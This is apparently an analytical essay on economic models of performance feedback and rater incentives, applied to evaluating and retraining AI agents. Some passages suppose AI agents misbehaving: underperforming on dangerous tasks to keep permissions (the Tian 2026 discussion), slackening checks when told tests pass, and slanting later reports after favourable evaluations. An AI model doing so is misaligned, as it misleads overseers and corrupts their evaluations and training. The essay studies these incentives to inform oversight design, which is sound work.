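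For a firm with only two workers, whether a forced distribution is better depends on how good the objective measure is. If the measure is poor, effort is hard to motivate by other means, so a forced distribution is better despite the loss of information. If the measure is good, it already motivates effort fairly well, so evaluations are mainly useful for telling workers about their abilities, and they are more informative without fixed quotas. A forced distribution also works only if the firm can prove that it gave the promised number of each grade, because a worker who sees only his own grade cannot check this.

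### When lenient grading improves incentives

Supervisors often dislike giving bad evaluations. *Subjective evaluations with performance feedback* (Zábojník, 2014), the published version of the same model, concludes that such leniency can improve incentives. The 2010 draft showed only that a lenient supervisor needs a steeper salary scale, but its formulas suggest how leniency could improve incentives.

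Suppose the supervisor in the numerical example enjoys giving good evaluations, so that an evaluation of $m$ is worth an extra $20m$ to her. With the old salary of $50m^2$, she would give the worker with an ability of 0.6 an evaluation of 0.8. The firm can restore honesty by adding $20m$ to the salary, so that the added cost of a higher evaluation exactly offsets her pleasure in giving it. The worker then gains more from a good first year, since raising his evaluation from 0.5 to 0.6 earns him an extra 7.5 instead of 5.5. The firm could also use this extra motivation to move the second-year bonus closer to its best level, because honest evaluations would no longer depend entirely on keeping that bonus low.

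The benefit comes from the steeper pay and depends on several conditions. Ability and effort must be complements, as in the rest of the model. The supervisor must bear the cost of the salaries, or she would have no reason to hold back praise. Whoever sets the salary scale must know how lenient she is and be free to adjust the scale. On the old scale, the same leniency would only have inflated evaluations.

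Other models are less favourable to leniency. *Biased Supervision* (Delfgaauw and Souverijn, 2014) notes that altruism and favouritism typically weaken incentives by loosening the link between effort and pay. A supervisor who likes a worker may give him a good evaluation however little he does. Unlike the supervisor in Zábojník's model, she may be spending the firm's money rather than her own.

Leniency may still be less harmful than severity. Marchegiani, Reggiani and Rizzolli (2016) ran a laboratory experiment in which failing to reward workers who deserved it reduced effort more than rewarding workers who did not. They had predicted this from loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. A worker who expects a bonus and doesn't get it feels that as a loss. The experiment compared two kinds of error, so it gives no reason to prefer lenient grades to accurate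 ones.

### A costly test as evidence about the task

An overseer may also know more about the task than the worker does. *Diagnostic Feedback under Hidden Task Difficulty* (Izgarshev and Lukyanov, 2025) models an evaluator who knows whether a task is easy or difficult and a worker who does not. Neither knows whether the worker's ability is high or low. Before the worker decides whether to make an effort, the evaluator can pay for a test that reveals the worker's ability to both of them. No payment or penalty depends on the result. Both value success, but only the worker bears the cost of effort.

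Ability and effort are complements only on the difficult task. Effort does most for someone close to the standard that the task requires. On an easy task, a very able worker will probably succeed anyway, while a less able one may need the extra effort. On a difficult task, the able worker is the one near the standard, and the less able one will probably fail whatever he does. In one of Izgarshev and Lukyanov's numerical examples, effort raises the chance of success by these amounts:

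| Task | Low ability | High ability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Difficult | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The worker makes the effort only if it raises his chance of success by more than 0.5. In this example, 90% of workers have high ability and 20% of tasks are difficult.

Suppose first that everyone knows which task it is. Bad news about ability then raises effort on the easy task and lowers it on the difficult one. On the easy task, an untested worker expects effort to add 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26, so he doesn't work. If a test shows that his ability is low, the figure rises to 0.8 and he works. On the difficult task, an untested worker expects effort to add 0.74, so he works. If a test shows that his ability is low, the figure falls to 0.2 and he stops. Good news doesn't change effort on either task in this example, because most workers already assume that they are able.

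Now suppose that only the evaluator knows the task. A worker who hears nothing expects effort to raise the chance of success by 0.8 × 0.26 + 0.2 × 0.74 = 0.356, so he doesn't work. An evaluator with a difficult task wants to say so, because a worker who believed her would work. But an evaluator with an easy task would say the same, because the worker's effort would raise her chance of success by 0.26 and she faces no penalty for lying. The worker therefore has no reason to believe the announcement.

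A test can convince the worker because it is expensive. Suppose it costs the evaluator 0.4, where success is worth 1. A worker who takes the test as a sign that the task is difficult works only if the result shows high ability. An evaluator with a difficult task then gains 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.32. One with an easy task would gain 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.22, so she doesn't buy the test. Even if every worker responded to it with effort, she would gain only 0.26 before paying for the test, which is less than its price. The worker can therefore conclude from the test that the task is difficult, and from the result whether his effort is worthwhile.

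In another equilibrium, nobody buys the test because workers would take it as a sign that the task is easy. Izgarshev and Lukyanov rule this out with a standard restriction on beliefs. An evaluator with an easy task loses by testing however the worker responds, so a worker who sees an unexpected test should rule out an easy task. The result therefore requires workers to reason carefully about why someone would pay for a test.

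If workers could see that the task was difficult, they would all work without the test, and the evaluator would gain 0.74 instead of 0.32. The test would then do harm, because it costs money and discourages the less able. She wouldn't buy it for an easy task either, since it would motivate only the 10% with low ability. In this model, the evaluator finds out about the worker because the difficulty of the task is hidden.

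Requiring the test for every task would also remove its value as a signal. Workers would still think the task was probably easy, so only those with low ability would make the effort, and their effort achieves the least on a difficult task.

The signal can work with an imperfect test. If the test is right 95% of the time, effort on the difficult task is worth 0.797 to a worker with a good result and 0.393 to one with a bad result, so they still respond differently. The outcome also holds if workers can choose how much effort to make, but it depends on the mix of workers and tasks. If most workers have low ability and easy tasks are rare, evaluators test only on easy tasks, and the workers who then make an effort are the ones with bad results.

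## When models recommend less feedback, and what retraining changes

In several economic models, an overseer may do better by delaying evaluations or making them vague, even if the worker would believe them. In all of these models, the worker himself bears the burden of his effort, and feedback can change how hard he works but not his ability to do the job.

### Why open results cost more

*The Incentive Effects of Interim Performance Evaluations* (Lizzeri, Meyer and Persico, 2002) studies a worker who cannot see his own results. Suppose he works for two periods. In each, he chooses an effort $e$ between 0 and 1, which is also his chance of success and costs him $50e^2$. The overseer sees whether he succeeded. She can pay him for successes but cannot fine him for failures, and she must decide whether to tell him the first result before the second period starts.

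| Pay for one success | Pay for two successes | Told the first result? | Expected successes | Expected pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 80 | No | 0.67 | 17.8 |
| 20 | 80 | Yes | 0.70 | 22.7 |
| 1 | 99.2 | No | 0.71 | 13.1 |

With the first pay scheme, telling the worker his result makes him work slightly more. If he knows he has succeeded, he can earn another 60 and raises his chance of success to 60%, but if he knows he has failed, he can earn only 20 and works just enough for a 20% chance. The larger prize that follows a success also makes him try harder in the first period. But because he works hardest when the payment is largest, he collects the large payment more often, and wages grow faster than output.

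In the third row, the overseer also chooses the pay, and she puts nearly all of it on succeeding twice. A worker who knew he had failed the first time would have almost nothing left to work for, but one who doesn't know still has a 36% chance of having succeeded, so he keeps working and the same prize motivates him in both periods. If she reveals the first result, she has to offer a separate reward to a worker who has just failed, and that reward reduces what he loses by failing the first time. She then needs at least 22.6 in pay to get 0.70 expected successes, however she sets it. Lizzeri and colleagues prove that withholding the first result is cheaper for a broad class of effort costs.

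The saving depends on her knowing those costs well. If she pays 95 for two successes instead of 99.2, his chance of success in each period falls from 36% to 14%. The saving also depends on her being the one who pays. Lizzeri and colleagues point out that a division manager who is judged on output and cannot change the pay scheme would reveal the results.

In an extension, workers differ in how valuable their effort is to the firm, and revealing this can be worthwhile. If half of them produce nothing of value however hard they try, telling that half so stops the firm from paying for useless work. Revealing whether the first attempt succeeded still isn't worthwhile.

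### Silence until dismissal

An overseer who alone sees the results may also lie about them to save money. *Contracting with Repeated Moral Hazard and Private Evaluations* (Fuchs, 2007) finds that under these conditions the overseer loses nothing by paying a constant wage and giving no feedback until she fires the worker.

Suppose effort costs the worker 1 a month and raises the chance of good output from 40% to 80%. To make effort worthwhile, he must lose 2.5 after a bad month, since effort lowers the chance of one by 0.4 and 0.4 × 2.5 = 1. If the overseer could keep the 2.5, she would call every month bad, so the money must go to neither of them. Fuchs mentions, in the 2005 draft of the paper, that some baseball clubs give players' fines to charity. A hard-working worker still has a bad month 20% of the time, so monthly reviews waste 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 a month on average.

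Reviewing two months together halves the waste. The overseer takes 12.5 from the worker, but only if both months were bad. That happens to a hard worker 4% of the time, so the average waste is 0.5 for the two months combined. If he slacks in one of them, the chance of two bad months rises from 4% to 12%, which costs him 8% of 12.5, or 1, exactly what the effort would have cost. The same threat deters slacking in either month. For any number of months, the expected waste stays at

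$$\frac{c\,(1-p)}{p-q}$$

where $c$ is the cost of effort and $p$ and $q$ are the chances of good output with and without it.

Pooling the months works only if the worker doesn't know how he is doing. If the overseer tells him the first month was good, he can no longer lose the 12.5 and has no reason to work in the second. Fuchs proves that when the future counts as much as the present, any informative message makes the best contract unworkable.

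The fines soon become absurdly large, reaching about 1,560 for five months. In a relationship with no fixed end, the threat of dismissal replaces them, because dismissal destroys the future value of the relationship for both sides. That value limits how harsh the punishment can be, and so how long the overseer can wait between reviews. Even without feedback, a worker who still has his job can infer that his record is not too bad. The result in this setting is only that silence does as well as any other policy, not that it does better.

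### Silence first, openness later

Ely, Georgiadis and Rayo (2025), in *Feedback Design in Dynamic Moral Hazard*, find that the best feedback policy starts with silence and ends with full openness. In their main example, a law or consulting firm watches for proof that an associate is good enough to become a partner. Only the firm sees the proof when it arrives. Once the associate knows, he stops working for the reward on offer, because other employers learn his worth at the same moment. The firm would like him to continue because it earns money from his hours.

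Suppose that for each year he works, the firm gains 1 and he loses 0.2. Proof arrives at a constant rate while he works, after one year of work on average. The table compares the best version of each policy.

| Policy | Expected years of work | Expected reward paid | Firm's net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tell him at once | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Say nothing until a fixed end date | 1.61 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
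| Silence for 1.39 years, then tell him at once | 1.64 | 0.65 | 0.99 |

If the firm tells the associate as soon as the proof of his success arrives, it gets each hour of work for the smallest reward, but he then stops working. If it stays silent, it gets more work, because associates who have already succeeded keep going without knowing it. By the end of the silent phase, that is three in four of them. But the associate knows that his effort may be unnecessary, so the firm has to promise a larger reward, which in this example is 0.8 for success in the silent phase and 0.2 for success afterwards.

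Silence comes first because of what a large late reward would do to earlier effort. An associate who could win 0.8 in the third year would lose little by idling in the first, so the firm would have to raise the early rewards as well. With a constant rate of success $\lambda$, a yearly cost of effort $c$ and a year's work worth 1, the silent phase lasts

$$t^* = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\ln\frac{1-c}{c}$$

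years, and it disappears when effort costs half of what it produces or more. *Paying and Persuading* (2025) finds a similar order in another setting. There the firm motivates the worker by controlling what he knows for as long as it can, and starts to pay him only once it has committed itself to telling him everything from then on.

The argument for silence also holds only if success is a single event. If the agent can succeed repeatedly, Ely and colleagues find that the firm should keep him fully informed and pay him for each success. An AI agent that handles thousands of separate requests is usually closer to that case than to the associate's. An AI agent working on one long task is more like the associate. For example, a coding agent might stop checking its work if it hears that the known tests pass, but keep checking if it hears nothing.

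### Blurred evaluations

An employer who pays bonuses cannot withhold all feedback, because a worker who gets one learns that he did well. In *Vague by Design*, Ostrizek (2019) asks how precise an evaluation should be when the bonus depends on it and the worker learns his ability from the bonus.

In a simplified version, the worker doesn't mind risk. His effort costs him 12 and raises the chance of good work by 0.6 if his ability is high and by 0.2 if it is low. Without effort, the chance is 0.2 at either ability. If he thinks both abilities are equally likely, he expects effort to add 0.4 to the chance, so the smallest bonus that makes him work is 12/0.4 = 30. The firm pays it 60% of the time, for an average of 18. Once he knows his ability, the necessary bonus is 20 if it is high and 60 if it is low. The firm's average payment falls to 16 for high ability but rises to 24 for low ability,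 so the overall average rises to 20.

The firm can limit this by being tough, which means never rewarding bad work and sometimes failing to reward good work. With an exact evaluation, a worker who gets no bonus concludes that there is a 25% chance his ability is high. If the firm overlooks one good performance in four, a missing bonus is weaker evidence against him, and he puts the chance at 36%. He then needs a bonus of about 35 next year instead of 40. But his pay depends more on luck, and the firm has to compensate him for that if he dislikes risk.

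Tough evaluations are also the best policy for an overconfident worker, because his overconfidence saves the firm money and tough evaluations slow his discovery of the truth. For an underconfident worker, Ostrizek recommends either exact evaluations, which correct the mistake, or lenient ones if learning is too expensive. In the last period, the firm evaluates exactly because it has no later incentives to protect.

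Vagueness about the grading rule has a different purpose, which is to spread effort across tasks. *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*, by Ederer, Holden and Meyer, considers a worker with two tasks who alone knows which is easier for him. If he is unsure how much each task will count, he divides his effort more evenly between them. Developers who hide some of their tests from a coding agent have a similar aim, and they can still report the agent's results accurately.

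Other models give more support to disclosure. *Optimal Rating Design under Moral Hazard* (2020) finds that full disclosure produces the highest achievable effort in a standard case where better results are reliably a sign of more effort. *Performance Feedback with Career Concerns* (Hansen, 2013) models a worker who is trying to impress his employer. It gives conditions under which full disclosure is better than none, though the best policy overall reveals middling results and hides very good and very bad ones. *Are Interim Performance Evaluations Optimal when the Evaluations are Subject to Manipulation?* (Jiang, 2021) finds that when workers can manipulate the reports on which the firm judges them, interim evaluation makes early effort easier to motivate but increases manipulation later.

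### Feedback that makes the agent better

Feedback does not raise skill in any of the four main models. In Lizzeri and colleagues' model, effort alone determines the chance of success, and in Fuchs's it depends only on whether the worker makes an effort that month. In Ostrizek's model, the workers' ability never changes. Ely and colleagues allow a version in which success becomes more likely as the associate accumulates work, but he gains that practice with or without feedback. Lizzeri and colleagues say in their introduction that feedback is beneficial insofar as it helps people do their jobs better, but they leave this benefit out to isolate the effect on incentives.

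Models that leave out the lasting effects of feedback may mislead even about people. Taylor studied the introduction of new performance measures in Tennessee schools. Teachers' contribution to their pupils' results improved, and it improved twice as much when teachers expected future scores to bring rewards. The improvement lasted after the rewards ended, which Taylor attributes to teachers having invested in their skills. This is evidence that evaluation can have lasting effects, though the prospect of rewards may have contributed more than anything teachers learned from their scores.

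For a trainable agent, the omission matters more, because changing what the agent can do is the purpose of training. The following illustration is the author's own, and its numbers are assumptions, not estimates. Suppose a truthful report of a shortcoming lowers an agent's chance of success by 0.1 on each of the $k$ tasks it does before retraining, perhaps because it becomes too cautious. Retraining on the report then raises the chance by 0.2 on every later task. If the agent does $n$ tasks in all, the report pays when

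$$0.2\,(n-k) > 0.1\,k, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad n > 1.5\,k$$

If retraining comes after 100 tasks, an agent that receives the report has 10 fewer successes by then than one that doesn't, and it makes up the difference over the next 50 tasks. An overseer who looked only at the first 100 tasks would conclude that withholding the report was better.

The threshold depends on how reliably retraining works. If only one round in four succeeds, the average gain is 0.05 per task and $n$ must exceed $3k$. If training on the report strengthens the fault, as some descriptions of faults may, no number of later tasks makes up for the loss. An agent whose overseer says nothing will also get worse if a test suite keeps passing the lookup table. If its chance of success falls by 0.1 after retraining, the report adds 0.3 per later task compared with silence, and $n$ need only exceed about $1.33k$.

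A developer can also avoid the early loss altogether by keeping a criticism out of the agent's prompt and using it in the next round of training. A worker has to hear a criticism to learn from it, and hearing it may discourage him. The agent would get no feedback while it works, as Fuchs would recommend, but the criticism would still change its parameters and would improve its work from the first task after retraining. The economic models cannot represent this choice, because in them criticism can only go to the worker.

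### Effort, beliefs and pay in AI agents

The models also assume that effort is unpleasant or expensive for the agent, but a company usually pays for an AI agent's computation. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026), the principal is the user of a language model, and the agent is the model's provider, who bears the costs and receives the payments. Theories of effort and pay apply fairly directly to that relationship, but they suggest how a customer might deal with a supplier, not what to tell the model.

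A developer can penalise a model for something like effort by subtracting from its reward for each token it generates. Training would then favour short answers where long ones add little. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) argues that a contract is an incentive only if the agent's policy can act on it, and that whether such an agent also responds to a contract should be measured. For example, Fuchs's threat of dismissal does not affect an agent whose behaviour does not depend on whether it will be used again.

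*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) shows that training can produce the required response. In one experiment, an agent was trained to choose between two small language models for solving mathematics problems, and to choose well for itself under the contract it was offered. The researchers then froze the agent and let a learning principal try 21 different shares of the proceeds over 3,000 episodes. The principal settled on a share close to the one theory predicts. Because the agent was frozen, the experiment does not show what happens when its results are also used to retrain it.

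The comparison between a model and a worker is weakest on pay. In reinforcement learning, the developer spends nothing on a reward beyond the work of judging the answer. The overseer in Lizzeri and colleagues' model saved about 40% of her wage bill by staying silent, but a developer has no wage bill. A developer also gains nothing by marking good answers as bad to keep the reward, so there is no need for the waste that keeps the overseer honest in Fuchs's contract. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) treats the design of rewards for language models as a game in which the developer moves first and the model responds, and compares it with the classical contract, where the principal has a budget and the agent has an effort cost. The order of moves is the same in both problems, so some of the mathematics carries over, but the reason for saving on wages does not.

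Beliefs about ability are harder to judge. In Ostrizek's model, they determine how large a bonus the worker needs. An AI agent that has learned to give up on tasks it expects to fail could respond similarly to news about its ability, even if it has no aversion to effort. Højmark and colleagues showed that changing what a model believes about its grader can change what it does, but they did not vary its beliefs about its own ability. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) studies an agent with mistaken beliefs about how its environment works. The principal infers these beliefs from the agent's behaviour and calculates the lowest payments that will guide an agent that holds them. The developer of a trainable agent could instead try to correct the beliefs.

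### An agent that learns what reports mean

A worker in these models interprets a report by considering the overseer's motives. A learning program can reach much the same result from experience. Suppose 30% of an agent's tasks are hard, and the overseer knows which ones. If the agent does a long check of its work, it gains 1 on a hard task and loses 1 on an easy one. The overseer wants the agent to do the long check every time.

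If she can commit to a rule, her best one is to call all the hard tasks and three in seven of the easy ones "hard". Half of the tasks she calls hard are then really hard, which is just enough to make checking worthwhile, so the agent checks whenever she says "hard", which is 60% of the time. Economists call this Bayesian persuasion. If she can't commit, her words are cheap talk. An agent that foresaw her temptation to call every task hard would ignore her and never check, just as workers ignore praise that everyone gets.

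Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, replace the agent that foresees with one that learns over many rounds which action works best after each message. The agent's regret is how much better it would have done by using the best fixed response to each message throughout. If its average regret approaches zero, an overseer who cannot commit does almost as well as one who can. She only has to follow the same rule every time, made slightly more honest to allow for the agent's mistakes, and the agent learns that checking after "hard" is worthwhile. If she starts to call everything hard, it learns that checking usually fails and stops checking. Persuasion and cheap talk therefore lead to much the same outcome with this agent, because it can rely on her record instead of a promise.

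With $U^*$ for what she would get with commitment and $\text{Reg}(T)$ for the total regret after $T$ rounds, her average result is at least

$$U^* - O\left(\sqrt{\text{Reg}(T)/T}\right)$$

where $O$ hides a constant. An average regret of 0.01 allows a shortfall of the order of 0.1, so the agent has to learn quite well before the difference becomes negligible.

Whether she can do better than $U^*$ depends on how the agent learns. A stricter kind of learner also has no regret about any pattern in its choices, such as checking when it should have skipped. Lin and Chen prove that an overseer can't get much more than $U^*$ from such a learner, even if she knows its algorithm and changes her behaviour over time. A simpler learner, which follows the action with the best average so far, reacts slowly to change. After 1,000 true reports of "hard", it keeps checking through nearly 1,000 false ones.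 In this example, building trust with true reports and then exploiting it with false ones still gets her no more than 60% overall. But Lin and Chen construct a case in which an overseer does significantly better than $U^*$ against this kind of learner.

All of this requires the agent to find out how its action turned out. The learner in the model gets a payoff that the overseer's message cannot alter, and compares that payoff with the message. The model therefore fits an agent that reads an overseer's comments in its prompt but gets its reward from a separate, reliable verifier. It does not fit an agent whose reward is the overseer's report, because that agent has no other payoff that could reveal the overseer's mistakes.

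### How evaluations change later behaviour

An agent may also respond to what the overseer will do with an evaluation. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) models an AI agent whose goals, abilities and actions may be partly hidden from its designer. The agent's abilities can change over time, and the designer influences the agent through permissions, rewards, disclosure and future opportunities. Evidence from monitoring affects which tools or permissions the agent gets later, so how the designer uses that evidence changes the agent's incentives during monitoring. If good results on a dangerous task would lead to restrictions, for instance, an agent that valued its permissions would have a reason to underperform. Better monitoring gives the designer more options, but disclosing everything it reveals is not always best.

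Feedback can also affect what the agent tells the overseer afterwards. *Feedback Design in the Shadow of Strategic Communication* (Kishishita and Tsujita, 2026) models a manager who decides how ambitious a project should be and an employee who knows the project's circumstances. Both want a more ambitious project if the employee has more potential, but his potential matters more to him than to the manager, because he keeps the skills he acquires if he leaves. He therefore exaggerates how favourable the circumstances are, and praise for his potential makes him exaggerate more.

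The manager's ideal level of ambition is the project's circumstances, a number between 0 and 1, plus the employee's potential. Suppose that potential is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.13, and the employee gives it three times as much weight as the manager does. The gap between their ideals is then twice the employee's expected potential. This gap acts like the overseer's bias in the model of three grades, so if it is 0.25 or more, the employee's messages convey no information.

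| Feedback to both | Gap | What his message conveys | Average squared error of the decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.18 | Favourable or unfavourable | 0.0548 |
| Low potential | 0.10 | Favourable or unfavourable | 0.0308 |
| High potential | 0.26 | Nothing | 0.0833 |

With feedback, the error averages 0.0571, slightly more than without it. The manager knows the employee's potential exactly, but when that potential is high she can no longer learn anything from him about the project. Kishishita and Tsujita find that withholding feedback can help only when the conflict of interest is intermediate. Full disclosure is best when the conflict is small enough that communication continues, or so large that there would be none even without feedback.

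Developers depend on AI agents for similar information, such as whether a test was flawed or a shortcut was available. An agent that had learned to prefer certain assignments might slant its answers after a good evaluation. But the employee's preferences in this model are fixed, while retraining could change both the agent's skill and its preferences. Retraining might also make the agent's later reports more or less candid.

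No published model appears to combine an overseer's private evaluation with the retraining of the AI agent she evaluates, although one may exist under another name. Such a model would have to let her send a report to the agent, the training program or both, and let the report change the agent's skill and its later candour. The illustration with $n$ and $k$ covers only the effect on skill, and it assumes the values 0.1 and 0.2, which a full model would have to explain.

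## Overseers' reasons to misreport, and ways to secure truthful reports

The managers in these models misreport to make a worker try harder or to pay him less. People who judge AI agents can have other reasons, because training changes the agent based on their reports. A programmer who reviews the date function might not explain how to fix it because she fears that a better agent will take her job. She might exaggerate her marks to push the agent towards the style of code she likes. Or she might fail code she would accept from a colleague, because she thinks an agent should meet a higher standard.

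### Experts who fear replacement

Zoë Cullen, Danielle Li and Shengwu Li studied whether people hold back what they know once they understand that it could train an AI system. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* summarises the March 2026 version of their working paper, which describes an experiment with 971 people from Prolific, an online survey platform. Half watched a video explaining that AI systems can learn from records of what people do at work, including their answers to this survey. The other half watched a similar video without this explanation. When offered a $10 bonus for survey data they had already provided, 41% of the informed group refused, compared with 25% of the other group. The informed group was also less willing to take future surveys at the usual pay.

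Many people on Prolific earn extra money by answering surveys, so a model trained on their answers could compete with them directly. That makes their choice similar to the one an expert faces at work. But someone who just dislikes the idea of a company using such records would also refuse, so we can't conclude from a refusal alone that the person was worried about competition.

*Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025), an earlier draft of the paper, explains withholding with a two-period model. The firm cannot observe what a worker knows, so it cannot write a contract that requires him to reveal it. Suppose his knowledge is worth 10 a year to the firm, and they split the gains from working together equally. Without AI, each gets 5 a year, or 10 over two years. But suppose an AI system trained on a full record of his first year could produce 8 without him. He then adds only 2 in the second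 year, so his pay that year falls to 1.

A worker who foresees this will hide what he knows. In the extreme case, where he loses nothing by hiding it, he contributes nothing in the first year, and the firm expects this and pays him nothing. In the second year they split 10 as before. Each ends up with 5 instead of 10, and the firm has no AI system. Both would gain if the firm could make a binding promise not to train on his work.

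In the survey for the 2025 draft, 70% of the informed workers wanted the right to sell their own work data. In the model, this right removes the reason to hide knowledge, but it can leave workers worse off than if there were no AI. If two workers know the same things, the firm can train its system on either worker's record, so neither can charge for his own. Each earns 5 in the first year and 1 in the second. If they bargain together, the firm cannot build the system without their agreement, so each earns 5 in both years. Cullen and colleagues therefore favour collective ownership, though their model leaves out disagreements among the workers.

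A smaller experiment compared people's willingness to share their expertise with AI systems and with other people. In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026) recruited 61 full-time professionals in human resources, management, sales and marketing. Each worked through a simulated problem from their own field, such as a customer's demand for a large discount, explained their reasoning and answered questions from two simulated coworkers. A language model turned this material into reusable advice. Participants then decided whether to let an organisation use it. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that AI systems would use the advice, and told the rest that human professionals would.

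Of the 30 participants with an AI recipient, 23 (77%) agreed to share, compared with 30 of the 31 (97%) with a human recipient. The difference is statistically significant, but with so few people its size is very uncertain. Participants with an AI recipient also expected to lose more of the influence their expertise gave them (4.1 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.1). When asked what had affected their decision, five participants with an AI recipient and one with a human recipient mentioned replacement. Fear of replacement is therefore probably only part of the explanation. Others doubted that an AI system could handle nuance. Participants who agreed to share released much the same kinds of material whether the recipient was an AI or a human.

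In both experiments, people openly refused to hand something over. Neither tested whether people give an AI system false marks, and a frightened expert has less need to, because she can withhold her explanation instead. If she has to return a verdict, she can write "fails" without saying why, and nobody can prove she had an explanation. In the experiments on revised answers, most of the improvement came from this kind of detail, so she could withhold much of what the agent needs while marking accurately.

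Employers could pay experts for teaching well. AEA RCT Registry's *Creating AI Coworkers* describes a trial in which employees supply the knowledge for an "AI Coworker" and receive incentives tied to its performance, which may counteract their worries about their careers. But if the same employees also grade the AI coworker, such pay gives them a reason to inflate its marks, so somebody else would have to measure its performance. In the 2026 study, participants with an AI recipient said more strongly than the others that they would share more if they could correct or withdraw their contributions later, or if they received credit when the system reused them.

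### Marks meant to teach a norm

People may also change their feedback because they want the agent to behave well towards others. The evidence comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and neither player gets anything if the other rejects the proposal.

In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) had 213 people respond to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10, half from an AI system and half from other people. The researchers told one group that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and showed them a picture of a webcam as a reminder. This group rejected more of the unfair offers ($1 to $3) than a group that was told nothing about training. The two groups treated fair offers alike.

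These participants might have hoped for better offers in the later session, where the bonus would be three times as large. Treiman and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with a third group, whose choices would train an AI that only other people would meet. That group also rejected more unfair offers than the group that was not told about training, and about as many as the group that expected to meet the AI.

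Teaching fairness cost the participants very little. They received 5% of what they earned in one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them 15 cents if that round was chosen, or about 0.6 cents on average. The experiments don't show whether people would give up a significant sum, and Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that larger stakes might change the result.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments of this kind, and people changed their choices in all five. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024), an announcement from the researchers' university, WashU. When participants later played again and knew that their responses would not train an AI, those who had trained one before kept behaving as they had during training.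 Treiman and colleagues conclude that the behaviour had become a habit. If graders form such habits, a developer who collects feedback for one purpose may affect what the same people later report for another.

It is less clear that the participants were deliberately teaching the AI. They were not asked about their motives, and Kool cautions in WashU's announcement that the set-up may only have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) supports this caution with later experiments. Participants trained an AI that would respond to proposals in a later session, including, for some participants, their own. A calculating participant would accept every low offer, taking the money now and teaching the AI to accept low offers later. Participants instead rejected unfair offers, which suggests an intuitive response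 to unfairness and counts against simple self-interest.

Knowing about the training may not be enough to change what people do. In *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), participants could decide whether their choices would train an AI and whether to read an explanation of how. Most agreed to the training without reading the explanation, and they behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training. Those who read the explanation rejected more unfair offers, though they may already have cared more about fairness, since they chose to read it. Whether or not reading caused the difference, the data would mix two kinds of feedback, and a developer could not separate them without a record of who had read the explanation.

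Whether such feedback is distorted depends on what the developer wants to learn from it. Suppose people normally accept 60% of $3 offers but accept only 45% when they think they are training an AI. A developer who uses the 45% to predict which offers people normally accept will get an estimate that is 15 percentage points too low, but the same figure may be the better guide to which offers people think an AI should make. Similarly, when the programmer fails a clumsy date function that she would have let a colleague keep, her mark is misleading about whether the function works but may accurately reflect her standard for agents. Asking her separately whether the function works and whether an agent should write code like this would let her teach that standard without misreporting the result.

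### Exaggeration to move an average

An overseer has a further reason to misreport when other people also give the agent feedback. Suppose two raters mark how heavily an agent should comment its code, on a scale from 0 to 1, and training moves the agent to the average of their marks. One wants 0.4 and the other wants 0.8. If both report honestly, the agent ends up at 0.6. If the second rater reports 1 instead, the agent ends up at 0.7, which is closer to what she wants.

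The first rater can respond by reporting 0, which brings the average down to 0.5. Neither rater can then gain by changing their mark. Both have lied, and the agent has moved away from the honest average of 0.6. Two raters who wanted 0.45 and 0.55 would also end up reporting 0 and 1, so the developer cannot tell a mild disagreement from a serious one.

A rule is strategyproof if no rater can get a result they prefer by misreporting, whatever the others report. The median is strategyproof when results lie on a single scale and each rater likes a result less the further it is from their ideal. If three raters want 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8 and report truthfully, the median is 0.5. If the rater who wants 0.8 reports 1 instead, the median stays at 0.5, and if she reports less than 0.5, the median falls further from her ideal.

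The median achieves this by ignoring how far the other ratings are from it, which is sometimes useful information. If three raters want 0.4, 0.4 and 1, the median is 0.4 and the average is 0.6. Measured by squared distance, the raters' total loss is 0.36 at the median and 0.24 at the average. The developer gets honest ratings, but the agent suits the group less well than one trained on the average of honest ratings would.

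*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that under existing training methods, a single rater who misreports can cause a large loss for the group. But it also shows that any strategyproof method must, in the worst case, do $k$ times worse than the best policy, where $k$ is the number of raters.

A lottery shows where a factor of $k$ can come from. Suppose the developer picks one rater at random and trains the agent entirely to that person's wishes. Nobody gains by lying, because a report matters only if the lottery picks its author, who then gets what they asked for. Let $u_i(\pi)$ be the value of policy $\pi$ to rater $i$, never below zero, and let $\pi^*$ be the policy with the highest total value. Rater $i$ likes their own choice at least as much as $\pi^*$, so the expected value to the group is at least

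$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k} u_i(\pi^*)$$

With ten raters, the lottery guarantees a tenth of the best possible total. The theorem concerns the worst case, and the possible loss is much smaller when raters largely agree.

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise that estimates each rater's preferences separately, combines the estimates with a median, and is cautious about behaviour that the data cover poorly. The method is only approximately strategyproof, but under their assumptions it approaches the best policy as the number of raters and the amount of data grow. Because this result relies on having many raters, it is of little help to a developer with three expert reviewers.

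### Weights that depend on past accuracy

When a developer later learns the truth, it can give more weight to the raters who were right. In *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Hao and Duan (2024) design a scheme that adjusts raters' weights this way over time.

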